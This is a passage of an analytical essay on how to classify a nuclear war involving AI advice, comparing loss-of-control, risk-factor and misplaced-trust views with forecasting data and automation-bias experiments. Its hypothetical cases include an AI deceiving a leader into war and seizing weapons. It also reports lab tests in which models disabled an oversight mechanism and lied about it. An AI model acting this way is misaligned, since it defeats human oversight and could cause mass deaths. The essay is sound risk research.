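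Instrumental convergence is also a reason to expect case 4 to be rare. A power-seeking system would normally have reason to preserve the data centres and power stations it runs on, and a nuclear war would destroy many of them. To cause one deliberately, it would need either a very unusual goal or machinery that could survive and run without people.

Case 6, the seizure of weapons, fits the control view most clearly because the AI takes the weapons against the state's will. It would still fit if the seizure resulted from a malfunction rather than a plan, since nobody could stop the system from firing. Carlsmith's argument would not apply to a malfunction, however, because it concerns systems that seek power.

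Supporters of the control view can disagree about case 5, in which a state authorises an AI system to launch and it does so in error. Some can say that the system had the correct objective and acted within its permission, so this was an accident with a badly designed weapon. Others can reply that authorising a system years earlier does not mean the state still controls it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports this reply, since it treats people's deliberate release of highly autonomous systems as one possible route to loss of control. The answer probably depends on whether the weapon's design let officers cancel a launch. If they could have cancelled it but failed to do so in time, they had control and used it badly. If the state had removed the means to cancel, so that an enemy could not win by killing the officers, it gave up control when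 it installed the system.

### Active and passive loss of control

Most discussions of loss of control concern AI systems that undermine oversight, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 calls this "active" loss of control and distinguishes it from a "passive" kind, in which people stop overseeing systems that have done nothing to prevent oversight. This can happen because people delegate important decisions to systems that are "too opaque, complex, or fast to allow for or incentivise meaningful oversight", or because they "strongly trust the systems' decisions and are not required to exercise oversight". The report bases the concern partly on research into automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. It adds that competition can push governments to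 delegate more than they otherwise would.

Case 3 could still count as passive loss of control. Suppose the blockade system has been right in every crisis for six years. The analysts who used to make the estimate by hand have retired, no rule requires a second opinion, and the president's advisers repeat the figure of 80% without checking how the system arrived at it. The system has not acted against any instruction, but nobody is really supervising the assessment any more, which closely fits the 2025 description of passive loss of control. If the advisers instead examined the figure for an hour, argued about it and wrongly decided it was sound, the same order would follow, but the war would be a mistake made under human control because people had exercised oversight.

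The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, keeps the distinction between active and passive loss of control but moves it to a footnote, and its section on loss of control covers the active kind. The footnote says passive loss of control comes with the "broad adoption" of AI, through over-reliance on it for decisions or other important functions of society. This seems to describe a gradual change in how a whole society runs, so one president's reliance on one system probably would not qualify. The main definition is also stricter than in the earlier edition, which required only that there be no clear path to regaining control. Regaining it must now be extremely costly or impossible.

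Even the 2025 edition's wording isn't fully consistent. It defines loss of control as having no clear path back, but when the loss is passive and comes from trusting the AI, the path back may be obvious. The president could regain control of the decision by asking one general how he would have judged the same evidence. Definitions based on what people are *able* to do avoid this problem. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes one from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The president never lost that ability over the blockade system, so case 3 doesn't meet this definition. Case 4 arguably does, because she couldn't reliably direct a system that was lying to her. The code also names deception as one possible source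 of the risk.

There may be no correct answer here. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a common and clear definition of loss of control in the AI literature and in other safety-critical industries, and found too little to support one. But supporters of the control view have a good reason to count only active loss of control. Their main argument was that AI is new because it may resist correction, and in passive loss of control nothing resists. A supporter who also counts the passive kind can include the blockade war again, but has to argue that it counts because people trusted a machine too much, which is a different view of what went wrong.

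Researchers also know much less about passive loss of control, which had received particularly little study according to the 2025 edition. Assessments of current systems therefore mainly concern active loss of control. The 2026 edition judged that these systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable a loss of control. In one set of laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. To cause a loss of control outside the laboratory, a system would have to combine several such abilities over long periods, and the report found that current systems could not do so.

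That judgement is from February. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August, repeats it but cites the safety report, so it adds little independent support. It also notes that systems do use their limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. In September, Axios reported examples of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, though it too repeated the view that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control. None of this rules out case 3, which can happen even if the system has no ability to undermine oversight. Case 4 may also require less than a full takeover does, since a system already in the command post would need to deceive only a few people for a few hours.

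### The routes it leaves out

The obvious objection to the control view is that it neglects other routes to disaster that may be just as likely. The typical respondent to the 2020 survey judged war to be one of these. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 states that general-purpose AI could have catastrophic consequences without any loss of control.

Carlsmith nonetheless gives a reason for focusing on power-seeking. A system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people step in. He therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and contain the problem before it threatened humanity's survival. This is persuasive for most uses of AI. If a hospital's software starts recommending the wrong dose, patients may die, but someone will notice and withdraw it. The argument fits nuclear advice unusually badly. The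 blockade system had no power of its own and didn't need to seek any, because it advised a president who could start a nuclear war within minutes. Nobody could recall the missiles after launch, so there was no time to correct the mistake before the catastrophe.

Supporters of the control view can also reply that different routes to catastrophe need different remedies. Research on how training shapes an AI's goals, or on how to detect hidden ones, could help against systems that deceive their operators but not against an honest mistake in an estimate. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point about "survival stories", the ways humanity might survive, each of which calls for a different policy. Scientific obstacles might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments might ban research that would make it so. If extremely powerful systems did appear, their goals might keep them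 from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones with destructive goals.

Preventing the blockade war would take different remedies, because it could kill everyone even if any of these survival stories came true. The president's system could be an ordinary one that no ban on extremely powerful AI would cover. It also didn't have the goal of destroying anyone, so an inspector looking for that goal would have passed it.

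The reply about remedies is therefore correct, but it is a better argument for dividing up the work than for narrowing the definition. Hospitals treat burns and fractures in different departments, but both are injuries. Researchers on power-seeking AI can safely leave the blockade war to others, as long as someone does study it. The danger is in using their narrow category to estimate the whole risk. Carlsmith describes his subject as one specific worry among many, and his estimates of 5% and later more than 10% cover only catastrophes in which misaligned AI systems disempower humanity. Quoting either figure as the total risk from AI therefore leaves out the blockade war.

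Other estimates have no such boundary. Yudkowsky and Soares's website lists several researchers' estimates of p(doom), including Paul Christiano's 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of people building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. His estimate isn't limited to any particular cause, so it would include the blockade war if it happened in those ten years, and even the war in case 1, which the leader would have started without any AI.

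## The view that AI adds to the risk of a catastrophe with another cause

On the risk-factor view, the blockade war is a nuclear catastrophe, and AI is one of the things that made it more likely. The deaths from blast, fire, cold and hunger all resulted from missiles that existed before anyone installed the AI system. The same advice would have done little harm if the president had had no missiles.

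This view relies on how often crises end in war with and without such systems, which is easier to estimate than what one president would have done without the advice. It also counts the wars that a system prevents, which the but-for view does not.

There is also a practical reason to call the war nuclear. Suppose AI raises the risk of nuclear extinction this century from 0.10% to 0.15%. Taking AI out of every command post would remove a third of that risk, whereas eliminating nuclear weapons would remove all of it. Arms control and reliable crisis hotlines would also help prevent wars that don't involve AI.

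### Sources and factors

The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes between existential risks and existential risk factors. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) summarises the distinction and applies it to AI. Ord's sources of existential risk are nature, nuclear weapons, biology, environmental damage, unaligned AI and dangers nobody has identified yet. A risk factor may not threaten humanity's future by itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity might well survive the war itself, but it could push the two sides to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to invent worse ones.

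Ord's list of sources includes AI only if it is "unaligned". The blockade system had no goals of its own, so the war would fall under his estimate for nuclear war, which is 1 in 1,000 by 2120. His estimate for unaligned AI is 1 in 10.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI can be a risk factor long before it matches human intelligence. Rivalry over AI between two nuclear states could turn into a military confrontation and make a first strike more likely. AI could also change what each state can steal from the other's computers or protect on its own. A state that suddenly gains a clear view of its enemy's plans may become more willing to attack. AI-driven social media can also leave the public misinformed and politicians unwilling to compromise, which makes it harder to respond to any danger.

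These are hypotheses about how AI could raise the risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen attach no probabilities to them and largely set aside AI's benefits, so their paper doesn't establish that AI makes nuclear war more likely overall. According to a summary by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, one team in the 2022 forecasting tournament thought AI might make nuclear first strikes more feasible, make them less feasible, or have little effect on deterrence.

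None of these pathways involves a leader reading a recommendation. Case 3 still easily meets the definition of a risk factor, because the advice raised the chance of war from 5% to 60%. Case 1 doesn't, because the AI didn't add to the risk.

### Harm without misuse or accident

Researchers often divide the dangers of AI into misuse, in which people deliberately use it to do harm, and accidents, in which a fault or oversight makes a system behave in unexpected ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, "structural risk", which, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen report, comes from how a system "shapes the broader environment in ways that could be disruptive or harmful".

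Suppose one state's AI learns to detect missile submarines accurately from faint sounds in the ocean. The state has no plan to attack anyone, but its rival can no longer be sure that its own submarines would survive a first strike, so the rival puts its land-based missiles on higher alert and gives its officers five minutes to judge a warning instead of ten. The first state notices and does the same. A year later, a fuel tank explodes at a missile base, the officers on duty mistake it for the start of an attack, and their five minutes run out before anyone can correct them. Nobody misused the AI, and it never malfunctioned.

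Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies the danger of war from an AI race as a "second-order" risk, meaning one that follows from AI's direct effects. If AI caused mass unemployment, for example, the political breakdown that followed would also be second-order. In Chin's model, the race raises tension between states until almost any event could set off a war. Chin concludes that the remedies depend less on how people develop AI than on how states manage their relations. Diplomats and arms-control experts already do that work, which supports the risk-factor view.

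It gives weaker support in the blockade case, where the harm came directly from using an AI system and a check on that system might have prevented it. The blockade war doesn't clearly fit any of the six risks Chin describes, though Chin doesn't claim they cover everything.

A war can result from both an accident and a structural problem. If the 80% estimate was wrong, that was an accident. But a forecast of an attack is a reason to strike first only if striking first would help. If both sides had been confident that their missiles would survive an attack, the president could have raised the alert level and waited. Correcting the estimate would have stopped this war, but a true warning in the next crisis would have put her under the same pressure to strike first.

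### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

In the submarine example, the war took a year to develop. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that people who discuss AI catastrophe have paid too little attention to such slow processes. They usually have in mind a "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligence, or something close to one, abruptly ends humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh adds an "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions from AI, such as misinformation, loss of privacy and unaccountable systems, gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this process to the build-up of nuclear weapons, in which each addition raises tensions slightly.

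The missile launches in the blockade example were sudden, but the AI was nothing like a superintelligence, so the war doesn't fit the decisive type well. It would fit the accumulative type if AI had been doing damage for years beforehand. For example, the analysts who could have checked the estimate might have retired, and a flood of faked videos might have convinced each country's public that the other country was preparing for war. The naval blockade, which had nothing to do with AI, would then be the final shock. Chin gives a financial example of a slow change that ended in a sudden failure. Automated trading spread through the American stock market over several years, and in the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and recovered in less than half an hour.

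Kasirzadeh would call a collapse of this kind an AI catastrophe. A supporter of the risk-factor view could accept the same account of events and still call it a nuclear catastrophe. They disagree about how much of the damage has to come from AI before the collapse counts as an AI catastrophe. Kasirzadeh leaves that threshold to other work, and without one, almost any collapse in a society that uses AI everywhere might qualify.

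In "gradual disempowerment", which Kulveit and colleagues discussed in 2025, humanity slowly loses control over the large systems it depends on, such as the economy, politics and culture, without any need for a war. In Chin's version, AI takes over paid work until people can't afford what they need to survive. It would be odd to call AI a mere risk factor here, because there is no other catastrophe for it to make more likely.

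### Sorting by who meant to kill

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort extinction scenarios by who, if anyone, intended them. They use "omnicide" to mean an event that kills all or almost all humans. Their five categories are unintentional omnicide and omnicide intended by states, institutions, individuals or AI. A scenario that fits more than one category goes into the first one it fits.

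The blockade war counts as an omnicide by states. The president meant to kill some of the enemy, though not everyone, and certainly not her own people. That is enough for Critch and Tsimerman, who borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer whose act also kills bystanders has murdered them too. In their example of an omnicide by states, governments program fleets of armed drones to attack whenever a rival crosses a "red line". One automatic response sets off another, leaders who try to stop the process look weak at home, and the machines keep fighting while the populations die out.

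Case 4, in which an AI system lied to a leader to bring about a war, also goes under states, because the leader meant to kill too and states come before AI in the order. The scheme therefore puts a war that an AI system planned in the same category as a war that followed from an honest mistake. Case 6, the seizure of weapons, goes under AI if the system meant to kill, and under unintentional omnicide if it malfunctioned.

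Deference to AI also appears in the scenario for unintentional omnicide, which resembles gradual disempowerment. AI systems become better than people at making policy but can't yet hold office, so they advise politicians who more or less promise to be a "rubber stamp" for their advice. At first the economy improves. Later, robots do nearly all the work and humans become a minority of voters. Solar panels replace farmland because machines don't need food, and most of the remaining people starve. Politicians who defer to AI could therefore cause unintentional deaths, as in this scenario, or intentional ones, if they follow advice to launch missiles.

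The blockade war can belong under states and still be partly caused by AI. Critch and Tsimerman present all five categories as ways AI could lead to omnicide, and in their scenario for states, powerful AI makes the conflict escalate. Their scheme shows whose intentions would have to be changed or restrained, not whether the war would have happened without AI.

### Counting the same war twice

Forecasters who give separate figures for AI and nuclear weapons have to decide how to count such a war. In the earlier example, AI raises the risk of nuclear extinction from 0.10% to 0.15%. If there is also a 0.30% risk that AI causes extinction without a nuclear war, and only one of the two outcomes can happen, the total risk is 0.45%. Forecasters can put the 0.05 percentage points that AI adds to the nuclear risk in three places.

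| Where the extra 0.05 points go | Nuclear | AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under nuclear | 0.15% | 0.30% | 0.45% |
| Under AI | 0.10% | 0.35% | 0.45% |
| Under both | 0.15% | 0.35% | 0.50% |

Each figure in the last row is the correct answer to a separate question. Nuclear war accounts for 0.15 points of the risk, and 0.35 points would disappear without AI, but adding them together is a mistake. The 2022 tournament's but-for rule produces such figures because the blockade war counts under both its AI question and its nuclear question.

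The published results don't show whether forecasters counted such wars twice. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 as 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear weapons, 0.012% from biological causes and 0.0043% from natural disasters such as asteroids. These add up to about 0.47%. The organisers asked separately for the total risk from all causes, and the median answer was 1%. Double counting would tend to push the sum above the total, but the sum is less than half the total.

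That doesn't rule out double counting, however. The total includes causes that forecasters weren't asked about separately, and the medians for each cause need not add up to the median for the total. Suppose one forecaster sees a 1% risk from AI and none from nuclear weapons, a second sees the reverse, and a third sees no risk from either. The median is zero for each cause but 1% for the total. If 0.02 percentage points of the superforecasters' risk were counted in both the AI and nuclear figures, the true sum would be 0.45% instead of 0.47%. Both sums are so far below the total of 1% that nobody could detect the error from the total.

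Some forecasters had such wars in mind when they answered questions about AI. One team, explaining its forecast of AI catastrophe, wrote that "the possibility of AI leading to nuclear war is increasing over time".

If a forecaster's estimates matched the superforecasters' medians, the overlap between the AI and nuclear estimates could be at most 0.074 percentage points, which is the whole nuclear estimate and about a fifth of the AI estimate. Double counting would therefore make a modest difference to the risk from AI, but the share of the nuclear risk that depends on AI could be anywhere from none to nearly all.

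How such cases are counted could matter more for catastrophes that fall short of extinction. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and AI a 2.13% chance. If AI would set off a quarter of those nuclear catastrophes and the AI figure leaves them out, moving that one percentage point to AI would give 3% for nuclear weapons and 3.13% for AI. AI would then rank as the larger risk, although nobody had changed their mind about what was going to happen.

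The experts' figures are even harder to add up. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 0.55% for nuclear extinction among 13 nuclear specialists, while 29 AI specialists gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI. These were different groups, and neither figure shows how its group would have divided up a war that belonged to both subjects. (The institute's nuclear summary lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in the tournament. Hadshar's has the numbers the other way round, which can't be right, since 88 superforecasters answered these questions.)

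The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, suggests that the breadth of the question can greatly affect how much people disagree about AI risk. People worried about AI and sceptics differed by roughly 20 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. They came closer on a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, which included major falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The worried group gave these harms a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. The longer period, and not just the wider definition, may explain some of the agreement.

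Nuclear war can also be a risk factor for an AI catastrophe. For example, survivors of a limited nuclear war might rebuild under a desperate government that rushes to develop powerful AI and loses control of it. AI would then cause the extinction, but the war would have made it more likely. A commenter on the essay *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* thinks that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect, because a war would make other dangers worse. Some estimates leave out these indirect effects. A commenter on a similar essay, *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, put the risk well below 0.1%, but only for nuclear war "alone and directly". If a forecaster counts indirect effects in the AI figure but not in the nuclear one, the comparison is biased towards AI as the greater danger.

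### Whether "risk factor" lets AI off too easily

An obvious objection to the risk-factor view is that it could be used to avoid ever blaming AI for a catastrophe, since every extinction needs some physical means. In Chin's example of a sudden loss of control, a superintelligence creates biological weapons and builds drones. Someone who wanted to protect AI's reputation could call this a biological catastrophe with AI as a risk factor. By the same reasoning, the seizure of missiles in case 6 would be a nuclear catastrophe, and the risk from AI would always be zero.

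Supporters of the view therefore need a rule for when AI is the source of a catastrophe. Ord's list suggests one, because it treats unaligned AI as a source whatever weapon it uses. A system whose goal is to kill everyone will look for a pathogen if it can't get missiles, so the danger remains without them. In case 3, removing the missiles removes the danger of extinction, because the system only answers questions about a war that can no longer happen. AI is the source in case 4 if the deceptive system would look for another way to reach its goal. Nuclear weapons are the source in case 5, and also in case 6 if the seizure was a malfunction.

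This draws the line close to where the control view does. But the control view excludes the blockade war from AI risk altogether, whereas the risk-factor view still requires an estimate of how much AI added to the risk of that war. Smoking is a similar case. A doctor may give heart disease as the cause on a death certificate, while health statisticians separately estimate how many deaths from heart disease are due to smoking.

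A single factor can account for most of a risk. If AI raised the risk of extinction by nuclear war from 0.01% to 0.15%, it would account for 93% of that risk, and calling it "only a risk factor" would be misleading. The shares of different factors need not add up to 100%, because one war may have several necessary conditions.

The defence works only if somebody makes the estimate and acts on it. Most risk researchers and funders divide their work by subject. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. A project to keep unreliable AI advice out of nuclear command posts could fall under either AI or nuclear weapons, and each funder could reasonably assume the other would pay for it.

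## The view that the danger is misplaced trust and people are responsible

In *Before Algorithmic Armageddon* (2024), Toni Erskine, a professor at the Australian National University, argued that the fear of future machines escaping human control obscures a serious problem with existing ones, which may increasingly advise governments on whether to go to war. A project to keep unreliable AI advice out of nuclear command posts would address that problem.

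On this view, the blockade war was a human failure. The president treated a forecast as fact, and the officials who put it on her screen had not made sure that anyone could check it. The system had no aims and gave no orders. Saying "AI did it" would excuse the people who chose to rely on the system.

### The case against blaming the machine

Erskine and Miller (2026) set out the argument in more detail in *Computer says, "war"*. They focus on existing technology, which could be used in decisions about war in two ways. A government could let an automated defence system respond to an attack by itself, or its leaders could consult a system that makes predictions and recommendations. They worry that AI imitates human judgement well enough to "entice those in power to cede responsibility for important decisions and actions", and doubt that the danger lies in AI developing unexpected abilities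 and escaping control.

A language model works by predicting which words are likely to come next. If it writes that "on balance, the evidence points to an imminent strike", the president may imagine that a careful analyst weighed the evidence, and defer to the model as she would to that analyst. Erskine and Miller go further and claim that language models always make things up, and that the result sometimes happens to match reality. That description is contentious, and the view that the danger is misplaced trust doesn't depend on it. Even a system that reasoned very well might have only one blurred photograph to work from, and a president who took its estimate for knowledge would still be misplacing her trust.

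Even an accurate system is easy to misread. Suppose the enemy plans a strike in one crisis out of 1,000. The system detects every planned strike and gives a false alarm in only 1% of the other crises, so it is right 99% of the time. Over 1,000 crises it will predict about eleven strikes, ten of them falsely. A president who knows the system is "99% accurate" may feel almost certain when it predicts an attack, but the chance of one is only about 9%.

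Erskine and Miller fear that people will treat such systems as agents that can bear responsibility, which would let leaders "off the moral hook". Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, likewise insists that responsibility stays with the humans who decide when and how to use force. Blaming the system could do harm only before an extinction, since nobody would be left afterwards to hear the excuse. If they expect to be able to say "the system recommended it", a president has less reason to wake another adviser and an official has less reason to pay for a second source.

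CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, an article from a security research centre at Stanford, shares part of this view. It objects to comparing AI with a sudden nuclear attack and argues that "artificial un-intelligence" is already disrupting society, for example through disinformation. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, complained that a large survey of AI researchers had speculated about human extinction without specifying how it would happen. He wasn't arguing for the misplaced-trust view, but that view describes a way extinction could happen with ordinary software and existing missiles.

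### From a useful tool to an order to attack

In the over-trust threat model, the danger begins years before the crisis, when a government adopts an AI system to save time. A president may have only minutes to respond to a warning, and generals fear that a rival with faster software will act first. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that American forces in the war against Iran used an AI system called Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Technology companies add to the pressure. When OpenAI and the defence company Anduril announced a partnership in December 2024, they promised to help operators "make faster, more accurate decisions in high-pressure situations". Erskine and Miller argue that such companies help create the military AI race they say they are responding to, and have commercial reasons to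 do so.

Next, the system correctly forecasts in forty minor crises that the other side will not attack. This record is very weak evidence that its first forecast of war will be right, because a program that always predicted peace would have had the same record. But the officers who work with it come to think of it as the system that has never been wrong.

Checking the forecasts takes time and almost never changes the answer, so officers check less carefully and eventually stop. ANU's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) warns that people who accept a computer's output without question also become less likely to maintain their own expertise. Using AI may also leave far fewer people to notice a mistake. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American army unit that used Maven needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 support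 staff in the Iraq war.

In the forty-first crisis, the system mistakes lorries delivering food to a missile base for fuel tankers and concludes that the enemy is preparing to launch. Or its advice may be skewed because its developers trained it mostly on crises that ended in war, which left the fullest records, so it overestimates how often a standoff ends in an attack. (Researchers have used war games to study what current language models recommend.) Either way, the president sees a figure of 80% and a ranked list of options.

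Finally, a person gives the order. Erskine and Miller expect governments to keep their promises to have a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, but fear that the human's role will shrink to "merely endorsing computer-generated outputs" that nobody in the room can understand or audit. The president in the blockade could sincerely say she had made the decision herself.

### Compared with the superintelligence model

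The table sets this threat model beside the one in which a misaligned superintelligence takes control.

| | Over-trust | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability needed | Enough for people to rely on it, which existing systems may already have | Far beyond people's in nearly every field, including strategy and persuasion |
| Goals | It needs none of its own | It has goals that conflict with human survival |
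| Who acts last | A person, who gives the order | The AI, or people whom it has deceived or overpowered |
| Failure or design | Either: it may misread the data, or correctly answer a badly framed question | It pursues its goals competently, but they are not the goals its developers wanted |
| Would aligning the AI prevent the harm? | Only partly, because an aligned system can still be wrong | Yes, if the alignment lasted |
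| Early signs | Staff rarely overrule the system, checks lapse, and nobody can make the estimate by hand | Systems deceive their testers, resist being switched off or gain access that nobody gave them |
| Remedies | Independent evidence, more time to decide, drills with deliberate errors, feedback on accuracy | Alignment research, tests for hidden goals, secure shutdown, limits on capability |

Alignment would help somewhat against over-trust. A system that accurately reported its uncertainty might add that the 80% figure depended on one photograph, and the president might then ask for another. But no alignment method would let the system identify a food lorry in a photograph too blurred to show what it is. The president might also ignore the warning, as people often do.

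The early signs of misplaced trust could easily be misread. As a system improves, its staff will have fewer reasons to overrule it, so a fall in overrides could mean either that the system has become more reliable or that people have stopped paying attention. To find out which, a ministry would have to insert false forecasts into exercises and count how many its officers caught.

Independent evidence is also harder to obtain than it sounds. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller think that several may build their own AI systems and bring the president competing assessments. They think this would worsen the problems of deference and opacity. It could help, since open disagreement between systems would at least show the president that the answer was uncertain. But if the organisations all bought their models from the same company, or fed them the same satellite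 images, agreement between the models would be weak evidence.

The two threat models overlap in case 4, where an AI system deceives a leader into starting a war. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that many risks from AI depend on human judgement, because an unreliable or misaligned adviser does harm only to the extent that people believe it or act on its advice. A second source independent of that AI would therefore protect the president against a lying adviser as well as a mistaken one, but not against an AI that seizes the weapons without needing anyone's trust, as in case 6.

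Misplaced trust best fits case 2, the false alarm, and case 3, where people followed the AI's recommendation. In case 5, people trusted the AI too much when they gave it permission to launch. Case 1 doesn't fit, because the leader would have attacked regardless of what was in the summaries.

### How readily people defer to machines

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. A "team member", described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then recommended an answer, which was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change theirs. They switched 23% of the time. Among those who received AI advice, people with the least background in AI switched about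 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Reliance on AI therefore seems to rise with a little knowledge of it and fall with a lot. But these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they don't show how much of the reliance was over-trust.

Kahn and colleagues separated the two by giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and comparing them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the correct answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because they include the many trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Cadets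 were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

This gives some hope that training can prevent over-trust, but the experiment can't show that training made the difference, because the cadets took the test in 2025 and the public took it in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar. Few of the cadets will ever advise a president, and an aircraft's wing shape is much easier to check than an estimate of what an enemy government intends.

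Experienced professionals do less well in an experiment closer to the threat model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly by inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

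Language models can have a similar effect. Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or the tempting one. People who consulted it followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it gave right answers and 31.5% when it gave wrong ones. Those with access were also more confident, at 77% on average compared with 65% for those working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

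These people were still better off on average with the chatbot. If it is right half the time, they solve about 51% of the puzzles, and by the same arithmetic they do better than they would alone as long as it is right more than about 36% of the time. Deferring to it can therefore be sensible for someone who has many puzzles to solve and cares only about the total. A president deciding on a nuclear strike can't rely on an average in this way, because after a single wrong answer there could be no later decisions to make up for it.

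Feedback makes people much less likely to accept wrong advice. Jones and colleagues had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with a language model that argued for either a right or a wrong answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time. *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (Wharton Executive Education, 2026) reports that Shaw and Nave's participants were also far more likely to reject wrong advice when they received immediate feedback and a reward for accuracy.

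A forecast of nuclear attack can't provide that kind of feedback. If the president strikes first, nobody will learn whether the enemy was about to attack. If she waits and no attack comes, the system's supporters can say that her alert deterred it. Officers could practise on simulated crises with known answers, but it's uncertain whether the lesson would carry over to a real one.

Jones and colleagues found that people tended to rely on a language model from the beginning, and relied on it less only after seeing it make mistakes. This doesn't fit the threat model above, in which people start out wary and gradually learn to trust an accurate model. Over-trust may therefore not require a good record, which would make it a danger from the first day a system is in use. A record of helpful advice may still matter, because it increased the language model's influence more than a human adviser's.

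### People also reject good advice

In the aircraft test, participants rejected correct AI advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues caution that some participants may have been confident in their own answers rather than distrustful of the AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different experiment. People overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those cases.

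Trusting AI too much and trusting it too little can both start a war, so such results don't refute the over-trust model. If the system forecasts an attack that isn't coming, a president who trusts it may strike first, while one who distrusts it will wait and survive. If the system correctly reports that the enemy is standing down, a frightened president who distrusts it may strike anyway. Telling leaders to trust AI less would prevent the first war but make the second more likely.

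The remedy is to help people tell good advice from bad, which is difficult. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* compared different ways of presenting an AI's advice. People followed correct advice more often with one version than with another (77.4% of the time versus 67.8%), but they also caught fewer errors (35.4% versus 43.8%). The presentation changed how much they trusted the AI, not how well they judged its advice. Explanations may not solve this either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that they don't reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. It also notes that people defer more when advice is harder to check, as a forecast of an enemy's intentions would be.

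Refusing to use AI could also be wrong. Filler argues that a commander who chooses a slower, less precise human process when a better AI system is available accepts avoidable harm. The philosopher Karina Vold, whose work with Harris favoured paying attention to the control problem, has suggested that AI advice could support tired, emotional commanders. An exhausted president on the third night of a blockade might well benefit from a system that could point out a less violent option.

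The experiments show that capable people often follow a machine's wrong advice, but they can't show how often a president would, because nobody has run them on heads of state who believe that their decision could kill millions. Horowitz and Kahn note that research on distrust of algorithms finds people more cautious as the stakes rise. That is a reason to expect less deference in a nuclear crisis, though fear, exhaustion and a short deadline are reasons to expect more.

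### False alarms, shootdowns and a Soviet computer model

History offers examples from real crises, although none of the machines involved used AI in the modern sense.

In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence ran a programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to detect American preparations for a surprise strike. A 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, described a KGB computer model that compared the two countries' overall strength. The model gave the United States a score of 100. Its developers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, but by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45, close to the 40 they considered critical.

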